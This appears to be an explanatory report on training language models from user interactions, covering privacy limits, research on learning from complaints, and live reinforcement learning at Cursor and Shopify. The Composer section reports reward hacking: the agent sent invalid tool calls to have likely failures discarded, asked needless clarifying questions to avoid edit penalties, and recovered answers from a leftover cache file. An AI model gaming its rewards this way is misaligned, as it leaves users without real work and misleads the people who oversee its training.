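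Differential privacy can still make a model much less accurate. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained entirely with differential privacy, with ε at most 2. Google rated it about as useful as ordinary models from five years before. A lab could reduce this loss by pretraining normally and using differential privacy only when it trains on user data. VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each passage of 1,024 tokens, not to each person, so someone who appears in hundreds of passages has weaker protection.

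Differential privacy preserves patterns that many users share, such as a preference for short explanations, but it hides what any one user contributes, such as the first complaint that a formula omits the last day of the month. It may therefore discard the data that is hardest to replace.

### How much data the law removes

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on user interactions and released it in Europe, so the law clearly does not prevent the practice. A rough calculation helps to compare its effect with that of contracts and refusals. Take 1,000 sessions of work with a lab's models, and assume that

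- half fall under commercial terms, and customers volunteer 2% of these;
- users refuse training in a fifth of the consumer sessions;
- a fifth of the remaining consumer sessions come from Europe, and privacy filters discard a tenth of those.

All of these numbers are guesses.

| Cause | Calculation | Sessions lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial terms | 500 × 98% | 490 |
| Users' refusal | 500 × 20% | 100 |
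| European privacy law today | 400 × 20% × 10% | 8 |

The lab can train on the other 402 sessions. If Europe required consent in advance and one user in ten gave it, the law would remove 72 sessions instead of 8, and 338 would remain. The counts also depend on the mix of sessions. If only a fifth were commercial, contracts would remove 196 sessions, refusals would remove 160, and the stricter European rule would remove 115, compared with about 13 under the present rules.

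The table understates the law's influence, because the law also affects the other two rows. European users have a right to object partly because of the GDPR. A lab that serves a European business usually handles personal data on that customer's instructions, and cannot simply use it for its own purposes. But labs also promise American businesses not to use their data this way, and those businesses have trade secrets to protect whatever privacy law requires. Most of the commercial data would probably stay out of training even without privacy law.

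Privacy law also restricts training on some subjects more than others. A session spent repairing a database or checking a proof contains little personal information, and a lab can keep nearly all of it after removing names. Conversations about illness, debt or a custody dispute are full of protected or revealing details. A lab that wanted to learn from patients how their treatment had turned out would face the full legal restrictions, and would probably do better to pay clinicians or recruit patients who explicitly agree.

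## Can a model learn from what users say in conversation?

Users seldom rate an answer, but they often react to it in their next message, as the owner of the March spreadsheet did. Most public research on this implicit feedback uses two collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, each with about a million conversations. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations without their names. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare anonymous models, so many of its users were testing the models rather than doing their own work.

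Users in these conversations often correct the model and rarely praise it. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify user messages from WildChat. They found that 26.5% asked for another attempt and gave some feedback, while 1.25% expressed satisfaction. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) counted only explicit feedback, and found negative feedback in 17% of follow-up messages and positive feedback in 1%. At 300 million conversations a day, either rate would give a lab at least tens of millions of corrections daily. Researchers disagree about whether learning from these corrections improves a model.

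### The case against

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether the content of a complaint is useful for training. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to users' requests in two versions, one based only on the request and the other also based on the old answer and the user's complaint about it. They then trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to give the new answers to the original requests, using 20,000 conversations for each version.

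GPT-4 graded the trained models on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short two-part questions that people wrote for the purpose. WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users, of which the researchers used 500. These are the results with WildChat data:

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
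| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, new answers | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, new answers | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, new answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the users' complaints raised Vicuna's and Mistral's scores on the short questions in MT-Bench, but on the harder questions in WildBench it lowered Vicuna's score by 4.6 points and Mistral's by almost 20. With LMSYS data, the complaints raised only Vicuna's score on MT-Bench and again lowered both models' scores on WildBench. Randomly chosen requests gave the best WildBench scores throughout, so the complaints did not help to pick out useful requests either. Most of Mistral's improvement came from copying a stronger model, which a lab can do without user complaints.

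Liu and colleagues suggest that the method teaches a model to guess at wishes the user has not expressed. If a user asks for a formula and then for a chart, training on an answer that includes both teaches the model to add charts when users haven't asked for them. That may help with short, vague questions, but it does harm on WildBench, where requests mostly spell out what the user wants.

Praise is a problem for a different reason, because some users were thanking the model for helping with something it should have refused. Requests that led to praise were also slightly more toxic than average. When Liu and colleagues trained models towards praised answers and away from criticised ones, Vicuna scored lower on WildBench than it did without this training, whichever of the two datasets they used.

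### Scoring each word in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use complaints without having any model write a new answer. Their method relies on the fact that a model can often see what was wrong with its answer once the user has replied. The training program takes the original answer and calculates how probable the model finds each word of it, given the conversation up to that point. It then shows the model the user's next message and calculates the probabilities again. Each word's score is the logarithm of the ratio:

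score of word i = log [ P(word i | conversation, next message, earlier words of the answer) / P(word i | conversation, earlier words of the answer) ]

A word gets a positive score if it looks better in hindsight and a negative score if it looks worse. Training then makes positively scored words more likely and negatively scored words less likely, in proportion to the score.

In the paper's example, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The calculation below uses invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

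| Word | Probability without the complaint | Probability with the complaint | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| wet | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |

The comma gets nearly all the blame because the answer should have ended before it. Once the model has written "YES, water", it is almost certain to continue with "is wet", whether or not it has been given the complaint. The probabilities of everything that could come after "YES" add up to one, so making the comma less likely makes stopping there more likely. A thumbs-down would have applied to the whole answer, including the correct "YES".

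When the program calculates the second set of probabilities, it includes an instruction to use the user's message as guidance for the answer. Without that instruction, the model might instead predict which answer came before the complaint. It would then assign a higher probability to the wordy answer, since users have no reason to write "I said YES or NO only" after a one-word reply.

The updates have the same average effect as training the model to imitate its own hindsight version, so the method is a form of self-distillation. In symbols, it reduces

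Σᵢ KL( P(· | conversation, earlier words) ‖ P(· | conversation, next message, earlier words) )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and the program holds the hindsight version fixed during each update. No stronger model is involved, and nobody has to label a message as positive or negative. Irrelevant messages also do little damage. When a user asked for an email and then typed an unrelated multiplication, the scores were close to zero.

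But the model can learn only what it can already do after a hint. If it can write the correct March formula once the user complains, this training may make it more reliable by leading it to write that formula the first time. If it can't interpret the complaint, the second set of probabilities contains nothing useful.

### What hindsight training achieved

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four open models on 14,000 WildChat conversations, which yielded about 50,000 combinations of a conversation, an answer and the user's next message. They scored the models on five tests. In AlpacaEval 2.0, an AI judge compares the model's answers with those of a reference model, and the score is adjusted for length. IFEval checks whether answers follow precise instructions. Arena-Hard provides two of the tests, one with hard prompts, mainly in mathematics and coding, and one with creative writing prompts.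 MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning. Each cell gives the score before and after training.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
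| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Qwen3-8B improved on every test, but most of the gains are small. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the model's 1.1-point gain there is about six more prompts answered correctly. Qwen3-4B had the largest gain, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, but it got worse at hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues think smaller models interpret users' messages less reliably.

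The choice of conversations also mattered. The 14,000 came from a subset of WildChat that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback. With 14,000 random conversations, Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval (to 50.7) and IFEval (to 84.5), but it slipped to 13.4 on hard prompts and 62.4 on MMLU-Pro. A lab would therefore have to search its logs for useful feedback, but if it has millions of conversations, it can discard most of them and still have plenty left.

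The messages that followed the old ChatGPT answers in the logs must have contributed to the improvement, because imitating the answers alone made the model worse. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only to imitate those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. In a separate experiment on writing style, another AI model played a user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, the trained Qwen3-4B beat its original version in more than 85% of comparisons. An AI model can therefore supply such messages in place of real users, as long as somebody tells it what users want.

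When a model acts on a computer, the response may come from a program instead of a user. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on whatever follows each action, including users' replies, error messages and test results. A scoring model rates the action and, if the reply explains what to change, turns that reply into a hint for hindsight training. An error message that points to a faulty line can serve the same purpose as a user's complaint, and a lab can generate as many error messages as it likes. Adapting to personal preferences does depend on people, but the paper's experiments on this used simulated users.

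### Do AI judges overlook the corrections?

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that Liu and colleagues' comparison of answers underrated feedback because an AI model judged them. They asked two models to improve faulty answers, with and without seeing the user's complaint. On 1,000 cases from real conversations, seeing the complaint raised the share of issues fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26% to 53% for a small one, Qwen3-8B.

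A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged the two improved answers without seeing the complaint, and usually preferred the one written without it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that when only the answer written with the complaint had fixed the issue, the judge chose that answer just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. Complaints led to more changes in content, such as corrected facts and logic, while the judge tended to reward changes in style.

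The evidence from real conversations has a serious weakness, because an AI model also decided whether each issue had been fixed, and it agreed poorly with a human who checked a sample. Cohen's kappa was only 0.24, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The figures of 70% and 89% are therefore rough, and so is the selection of cases that the judge supposedly got wrong. The test also favours feedback by design, because it measures whether the new answer deals with the user's complaint, and a model that has read the complaint has an advantage.

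Don-Yehiya and colleagues avoided much of this uncertainty by inserting errors into good answers, for example by reversing a condition in a program or leaving out an essential detail. They therefore knew the right answer, and kappa was 0.81. Feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the small model's from 42.7% to 77.9%. When only the answer written with feedback was right, the judge picked it in 54.6% of the large model's cases and 80.9% of the small model's. The bias thus seems real, and it is worst for errors that a strong model cannot find by itself.

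This does not fully explain Liu and colleagues' results. GPT-4 graded both of their benchmarks with the same instructions, yet training on complaints raised scores on one and lowered them on the other. Biased judging could explain the difference only if the bias were worse on harder questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results make that plausible, but they trained no models and so did not test it directly.

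They also suggest that if an AI judge cannot recognise a correction, the user knew something that the model's weights do not contain, and a lab could not get it by having models teach themselves or each other. A paid accountant could still supply it, however. On real conversations, the advantage of feedback was also smaller for the stronger model, at 19 points against 27, because that model fixed more issues without help.

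### How much of the gain depends on users' feedback

Jin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, ran a comparison that comes close to the replacement test. They had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite unsatisfactory answers in response to users' feedback, then trained it to prefer the new versions. A second copy learned from its own rewrites of the same answers, made without the feedback. They also built a test, UserEval, in which an AI judge uses real WildChat users' earlier conversations to estimate how those users would rate an answer.

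| Test | Before training | Without feedback | With feedback | Share of the gain achieved without feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 20.9 | 34.7 | 35.2 | 97% |
| Arena-Hard | 21.3 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 96% |
| UserEval | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 | 71% |

Feedback added almost nothing on the two standard tests, but it made a clearer difference on UserEval, which rewards answers that suit a particular person. These results fit the idea that a model mainly learns from conversations how to please its users, although both copies learned from real users' requests.

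The experiment may have understated the value of feedback. Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers in the logs with new ones from Llama, so some users' complaints referred to faults the new answers didn't have. AI judges also graded all three tests and may have overlooked corrections in the way Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe.

Jin and colleagues also report that the model's average score on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. No open dataset contained real conversations about complex reasoning, so they simulated users, using 10,000 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems in which human annotators had already marked the faulty steps. The simulated user would say, for example, that step 3 seemed to contain an error. The model improved even though nobody gave it the right answer, and the gains extended to science questions. This suggests that corrections can teach reasoning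 when the person giving them knows where the error is. In this experiment, however, that knowledge came from annotators, whom a lab can hire.

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest result against Liu and colleagues on the harder benchmark. The researchers used answers that had annoyed users as bad examples, and had the model write good ones after reading the complaints. Qwen2.5-7B's score on WildBench rose from 48.7 to 51.7, and the 14-billion-parameter version's rose from 55.1 to 58.3. The smaller model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 9 points, but by only 3 after adjusting for length, so much of that gain came from longer answers.

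DRIFT took its bad examples from old versions of ChatGPT and its good ones from the newer Qwen2.5. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to avoid the older models' typical answers, whether or not users disliked them. Repeating the training with randomly chosen ChatGPT answers as the bad examples would show how much the complaints contributed.

Labs can also use conversations to train a scoring model, which rates other models' answers. Peng and colleagues built one from 186,000 WildChat exchanges without paying anyone to compare answers. Their 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a scoring model rates correct answers above merely stylish ones. The best conventional scoring model they tested scored 62.8%, though several conventional models beat theirs on the more general RewardBench.

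A small number of bad labels could undo much of this. Users often object when a model rightly refuses a request, so Peng and colleagues corrected the labels in 572 cases where the refusal was justified. Without these corrections, their smaller scoring model's accuracy at recognising proper refusals fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Thumbs-up ratings carry a related risk, since users may reward flattery.

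Both Peng and Jin found that the same amount of feedback worked better when it came from more people. Jin and colleagues compared 10 users with 1,268. This is a reason to collect feedback from many people, but even a lab with a hundredth of ChatGPT's users could sample far more people than either study did.

### Separating corrections from preferences

If one accountant wants every formula explained in a single sentence, the model should not start doing that for everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had an AI model judge which pieces of feedback should apply to any user who asked the same question, and it selected only 47.9%. The rest might help personalise a product.

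In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a training method called SLIFT around this distinction. It splits each message into parts and compares each part with the original request. In the spreadsheet case, "the total leaves out 31 March" is a fix, because no correct answer could ignore it. "Put the result in bold" is a refinement that other users may not want, and "now write an email to my accountant" has nothing the model could learn about the formula. When Qwen3-8B sorted the feedback that Peng and colleagues had collected, 19.4% of the parts were fixes, 42.9% were refinements and 37.7% had no use.

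SLIFT uses hindsight training to turn fixes into default behaviour. A separate set of added weights learns when to suggest a refinement and when to leave the answer alone. Ministral3-14B gained 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, while its MMLU-Pro score fell by 0.1. Li and colleagues note that WildChat users rarely asked for the kind of reasoning MMLU-Pro tests. Sorting the feedback improved instruction following but could not add knowledge missing from the conversations.

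They also compared real feedback with feedback from simulated users. An AI annotator checked whether each first piece of feedback was relevant, identified the problem, and was specific enough to act on. Real users' feedback met all three conditions in 50.4% of tasks, compared with 97.0% for simulated users. Simulated feedback is easier to train on, but it reflects what a model or its designers expect users to care about, so it would not reveal a problem that neither had thought of.

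### Thanked and unnoticed failures

Most of these experiments trained a model once or a few times on old conversations, unlike Cursor's training on live use. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated a model learning from its users every night. In most of the 127 runs, a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, spent each day shopping for simulated customers in an online store. A judge then decided which attempts the model should learn from. When the judge knew the true outcomes, the model's score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

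Results were much worse when the judge, a second small model, was given only the customers' requests and reactions. In three of five runs, the judge wrongly scored at least one polite farewell as a success on the first night. One customer, for example, had thanked the shopping model warmly for trying, then left without the shoes. The shopping model learned to repeat such failures, stopped buying anything, and did not recover during the two-week test.

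Kongsilp then built a judge that first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. Four of five runs came close to the ideal result for two weeks, but by day 60 they had dropped to between 9 and 22, even though at least 90% of what they learned was correct. They were learning from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 with the all-knowing judge. Kongsilp does not know whether having so few attempts to learn from caused the decline.

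In a customer-service test, the customers could not see whether the model had updated the company's database correctly, so they sincerely thanked it even when it had failed. The judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations the judge chose for training were failures. Over 30 days, the success rate of a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 23% to 4%. Learning from the true outcomes also lowered the rate, to 13%, so mistaken thanks were not the only problem.

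Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, those with a higher share of failures among the lessons tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). The correlation is partly circular, since a model that has stopped working produces only failures to learn from. The models were also tiny, and on the shopping site they mostly learned to complete a purchase. A frontier lab could test each update before releasing it and discard any that made the model worse, but even a very good judge of customers' reactions can't recover information the customers never had.

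*Learning on the Job* (2026) avoids the problem by checking the database directly. Its agents keep their weights fixed and store what they learn in a memory. With the weaker of two kinds of feedback, they find out after each task only whether the database ended in the right state. The paper compares this to a customer confirming that an issue is resolved, but in Kongsilp's test the customers' confirmation was usually wrong. A lab that can check the database gets better feedback from it than from customers, and in a simulated business it can always check.

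Real users miss many failures too. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to assess 100,000 WildChat conversations. It found a failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign of a problem. Only 12% of the failures were plainly visible from the user's reaction. Many users leave after a single request, but even in longer conversations, users gave no sign of half the failures.

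Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old requests. The newer models failed much less often, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The finding about invisibility is weak, because each conversation had only one user message, so nobody could have complained. Still, subtler errors are probably harder for users to notice. If so, users' messages become less informative as models improve, at least where users cannot test the output.

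### From small models to frontier models

The largest model trained on real users' conversations in these studies had 14 billion parameters, a fifth as many as the older Llama 3 70B. Most of the gains were in following instructions or in writing answers that an AI judge preferred. The benchmark closest to a test of general knowledge and reasoning was MMLU-Pro, where training on real conversations changed scores by less than one point. None of the studies tested long, difficult work such as rebuilding a company's accounts over several days.

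It is hard to tell how the results would change with model size. Learning from complaints made Qwen3-4B worse on hard prompts but not Qwen3-8B, perhaps because a stronger model understands complaints better. But a stronger model also needs fewer complaints. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, fixed 70% of the issues without help. A frontier model could learn very well from corrections but have few users who can correct it on hard problems.

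Labs also have better conversation data than academics do. WildChat records what people asked a free chatbot in 2023 and 2024, and users' complaints in it are about answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI and Anthropic have recent conversations with their own models, including programming sessions in which an expert spends hours correcting the model's work. Models might learn much harder skills from these conversations than from WildChat, and the public experiments do not rule this out.

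A lab could find out by training two copies of a frontier model, one on its users' corrections and the other on corrections from paid experts or other models. It could then compare the two copies on tasks that the current model fails. No lab seems to have published such a comparison.

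## What happens when a model is trained continuously on live product use?

The academic experiments trained models on old complaints, usually about another model's answers. Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, retrains its own models several times a day on users' latest interactions with them, and has described the process in some detail. According to Cursor (2026), SpaceX finished buying the company in August 2026. Ehsan (2026, *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*) reported in December that the editor had taken on SpaceX's Grok brand.

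### Tab and the value of silence

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor, so it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Programmers accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key, but wrong suggestions distract them, so the model must also judge whether a prediction is worth showing. In 2022, GitHub's Copilot, a rival product, used a separate small model for this and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how they trained Tab itself to decide when to make no suggestion.

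In their simplified version, Tab earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing the suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when p is above 25%. At 40% the expected reward is +0.15, while at 10% it is −0.15, so showing nothing is better. Cursor can set any other threshold t by making the reward 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

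The new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). For example, if they used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions (a guess), they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70. Tab has become much less annoying, but these figures don't suggest that it can predict edits the old version could not.

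This improvement would be hard to get without users. A lab could compare Tab's predictions with the code programmers later wrote, but that would not show how much they minded being interrupted by its suggestions.

### Why the data has to be fresh

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, a kind of reinforcement learning that relies on this formula:

gradient of average reward = average of [ reward × gradient of log P(action | state of the code) ]

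An action here is either a particular suggestion or no suggestion. The formula holds only if the actions come from the current version of the model Cursor is training and appear as often as that version chooses them. Such data is called on-policy.

Suppose one version of Tab closes a certain kind of bracket wrongly half the time, and an update reduces this to one time in fifty. The mistake is then 25 times as common in the old logs as in the new version's output. Continuing to train on those logs would penalise the mistake at the old rate, and might teach the model to stop closing such brackets at all. Reweighting the logs can correct the proportions, but it can't add behaviour that the old version never showed, including any new mistakes that came with the update.

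Cursor therefore has to release each version to find out how to improve the next. Rolling out a version of Tab and collecting the data for another training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson and colleagues call this approach unusual and say most other providers train on fixed datasets or pay people to label data, then release a new model every few months. However, on-policy data can also come from a model's own attempts in a simulation, without any users.

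### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer is Cursor's agent model, which takes a request in plain language, reads files, runs commands and edits code across a whole project. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor had extended live training to it. Each cycle has six steps:

1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer to users.
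2. The editor records how they respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions.
3. Cursor turns the responses into rewards.
4. The training program calculates how to change all the model's weights, and changes them.
5. Cursor tests the new version to check that it has not become significantly worse at anything.
6. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and the cycle starts again.

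The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version that Cursor is about to update. The rewards are still noisy, and each update needs a large batch of interactions to improve the model.

The tests in the fifth step include CursorBench, which Cursor builds from its own engineers' coding sessions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares CursorBench with two versions of SWE-bench, a public test based on bug reports. The median CursorBench task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench, and its instructions are much shorter and vaguer. In one task, the model gets a brief complaint about a failed retry and must work out from the code and server logs that another program introduced the bug.

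Cursor measured the effect of live training on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results.

| Measure | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Edits that stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (the delay in responding) | −10.3% |

Behaviour in real work is better evidence than an AI judge's opinion, and all three measures improved, though the first two changes are small. If 80% of edits stayed in the codebase before (a guess) and the change is relative, about 82% stay now. Cursor gives no margin of error and does not say how many updates these improvements took. An edit may also stay because nobody has noticed that it is wrong.

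Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding sessions, which Jackson and colleagues say has worked very well. They argue for adding live use because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. A copy of a code repository responds to a command just as the original would, but it is much harder to imitate a programmer who asks for one thing, means something slightly different and changes the plan halfway through. Other models can play the user, but Composer then trains on their mistakes about people. By this argument, users mainly teach Composer what people want, since simulation can already teach it whether code works.

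### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer also learned to protect its reward in ways that didn't help users. To read a file or run a command, it sends a tool call, an instruction in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, and Composer learned to send invalid calls when it was likely to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that success earns +1, failure earns −1, and a task has a 20% chance of success. Attempting the task with valid calls has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, whereas a discarded example gives a reward of 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

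In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer was not penalized for code it didn't write. It learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not penalize asking too often. Editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

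Both tricks work on the same principle as Tab's silence. Cursor deliberately gave Tab a reward of zero for doing nothing, and set the threshold so that Tab would stay silent when that was best for the programmer. It accidentally gave Composer a similar way to avoid a penalty, but without such a threshold.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training offers more opportunities for reward hacking, because the model can exploit any weakness in how Cursor collects and scores data. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object. Each attempt therefore helps Cursor find a weakness to fix.

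The examples give this argument only limited support. Cursor caught the excessive questions through its own monitoring, and does not say that users complained about them. It also catches cheating in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how AI monitoring tools helped discover that a model, asked to rebuild a deleted feature, had recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file. Users will certainly notice an agent that asks questions all day and writes no code, but they are much less likely to notice code that runs smoothly and gives a slightly wrong result.

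### How much of Composer's strength comes from users

Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor first continued its pretraining on a large collection of data, most of it code, then gave it reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* credits these two stages for the improvement over Kimi. These are the scores when Cursor ran each model in its own software:

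| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Composer 2 gained 25 points over Kimi on CursorBench, which brought it close to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a leading model at the time. But on SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2's score was almost the same as the 73.0 that Moonshot reported for Kimi. Much of what Cursor added may therefore be skill at the kind of work people do in Cursor, with Cursor's tools.

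Gains from live training can't be compared directly with gains on CursorBench because they are measured in different units. A 2% rise in edits that users keep could go with a gain of several points on CursorBench or with none. But the people who built Composer 2 describe live training as a finishing step. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, research lead Federico Cassano explains that Cursor can't use it to create a model from scratch, because people won't use a bad model and so won't give feedback. The model first learns to reason and use tools in simulation. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure, called live training the "cherry on top", and Cassano hoped it would one day contribute more.

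They also explain why models learn more efficiently in simulation. There, a model can make 16 or even 128 attempts at the same task, and the training program compares the results. If 4 attempts out of 16 succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. A user's request yields only one attempt. If it fails, the only way to distinguish a poor attempt from a nearly impossible task is to average over a great many users. Live training also leaves processors idle while Cursor waits for fresh data. Dzhulgakov put a step of simulated training at 5 to 15 minutes, so 20 to 60 steps fit into the five hours of a live cycle. Live experiments are also riskier, because strange behavior may drive a customer away instead of just wasting some computing power.

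But users contributed to Composer 2 in other ways. Cursor chose the mix of simulated tasks to reflect the most common uses of its product. Cassano also agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that Cursor's position gave it unusual access to code for the extra pretraining. A company with no users would have had to guess the mix and get its code elsewhere. For the simulated sessions themselves, Cassano pointed to the very large number of working repositories that anyone can find on GitHub.

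Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same version of Kimi as Composer 2, but used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. During training, the model began to get most problems right. A model learns little from tasks it nearly always gets right, so Cursor had to keep selecting and creating harder ones. In one method, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, the model tries to rebuild it, and the program's own tests grade the result. Ordinary user requests would also teach the model little, because it would nearly always get them right.

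In July 2026, Cursor listed Composer 2.5 at 63.2% on a newer version of CursorBench, at an average cost of $0.55 a task. Anthropic's Fable 5, a general model, scored 72.9% at its highest setting and cost $18.02 a task, about 33 times as much. That difference in cost matters a great deal to customers, but Fable 5 still did better on the hardest tasks.

### Shopify's daily repairs

The e-commerce company Shopify runs a daily training loop for an agent that answers merchants' questions about their shops, such as which products are almost out of stock. The agent writes a database query, runs it and explains the result. Shopify first built the agent on a frontier model, then trained a smaller model to replace the frontier one.

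Its rewards don't come directly from merchants' reactions. Product experts score a sample of conversations for completeness, execution, quality of response and safety, and explain each score. Shopify uses these scores and explanations to calibrate an AI judge, then checks whether the judge would have predicted the results of earlier A/B tests. The judge searches anonymised conversations for failures. Several frontier models criticise each failure, and another step merges their criticisms into a single instruction, which Shopify inserts before the merchant's request. The agent then tries again. The new answer becomes training data if the judge accepts it. Otherwise, human annotators correct the conversation.

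The small model first learns to imitate the repaired conversations, including the reasoning in them. It then makes several attempts at each request, and the judge scores them. Shopify repeats the training every day on old and new data together so that the model retains what it learned earlier.

Shopify reports that the small model now gives better answers than the frontier model, and estimates that using it would cut the cost of serving answers from $27 million a year to about $1 million. Shopify publishes no quality scores. If it measured quality with the same judge that supplied the rewards, the comparison favours the small model, which was trained to satisfy that judge.

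Merchants supply the difficult cases in this loop, while frontier models and paid experts supply the corrections. This works well for a company that wants a cheap, specialized model and can use a stronger model to correct it. A frontier lab fixing the failures of its own best model has no stronger model to use.

### User data in a frontier model

Cursor and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) jointly built Grok 4.5, a general frontier model released in July 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* states that the training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, covering existing software and developers' work with agents. That much user data is on the scale of pretraining. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks, according to the company's figures.

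This is a stronger sign that user data can help a frontier model than anything in the A/B tests, but it doesn't show how much, because Cursor published no version of Grok 4.5 trained without the data. The announcement also describes training on a fixed collection of past interactions, not on each day's use. For reinforcement learning, Cursor and SpaceXAI used specially built problems, many designed so that even frontier models would fail. CursorBench scores don't show how much the user data helped either, because a copy of Cursor's own code accidentally ended up in the training data and gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on that test.

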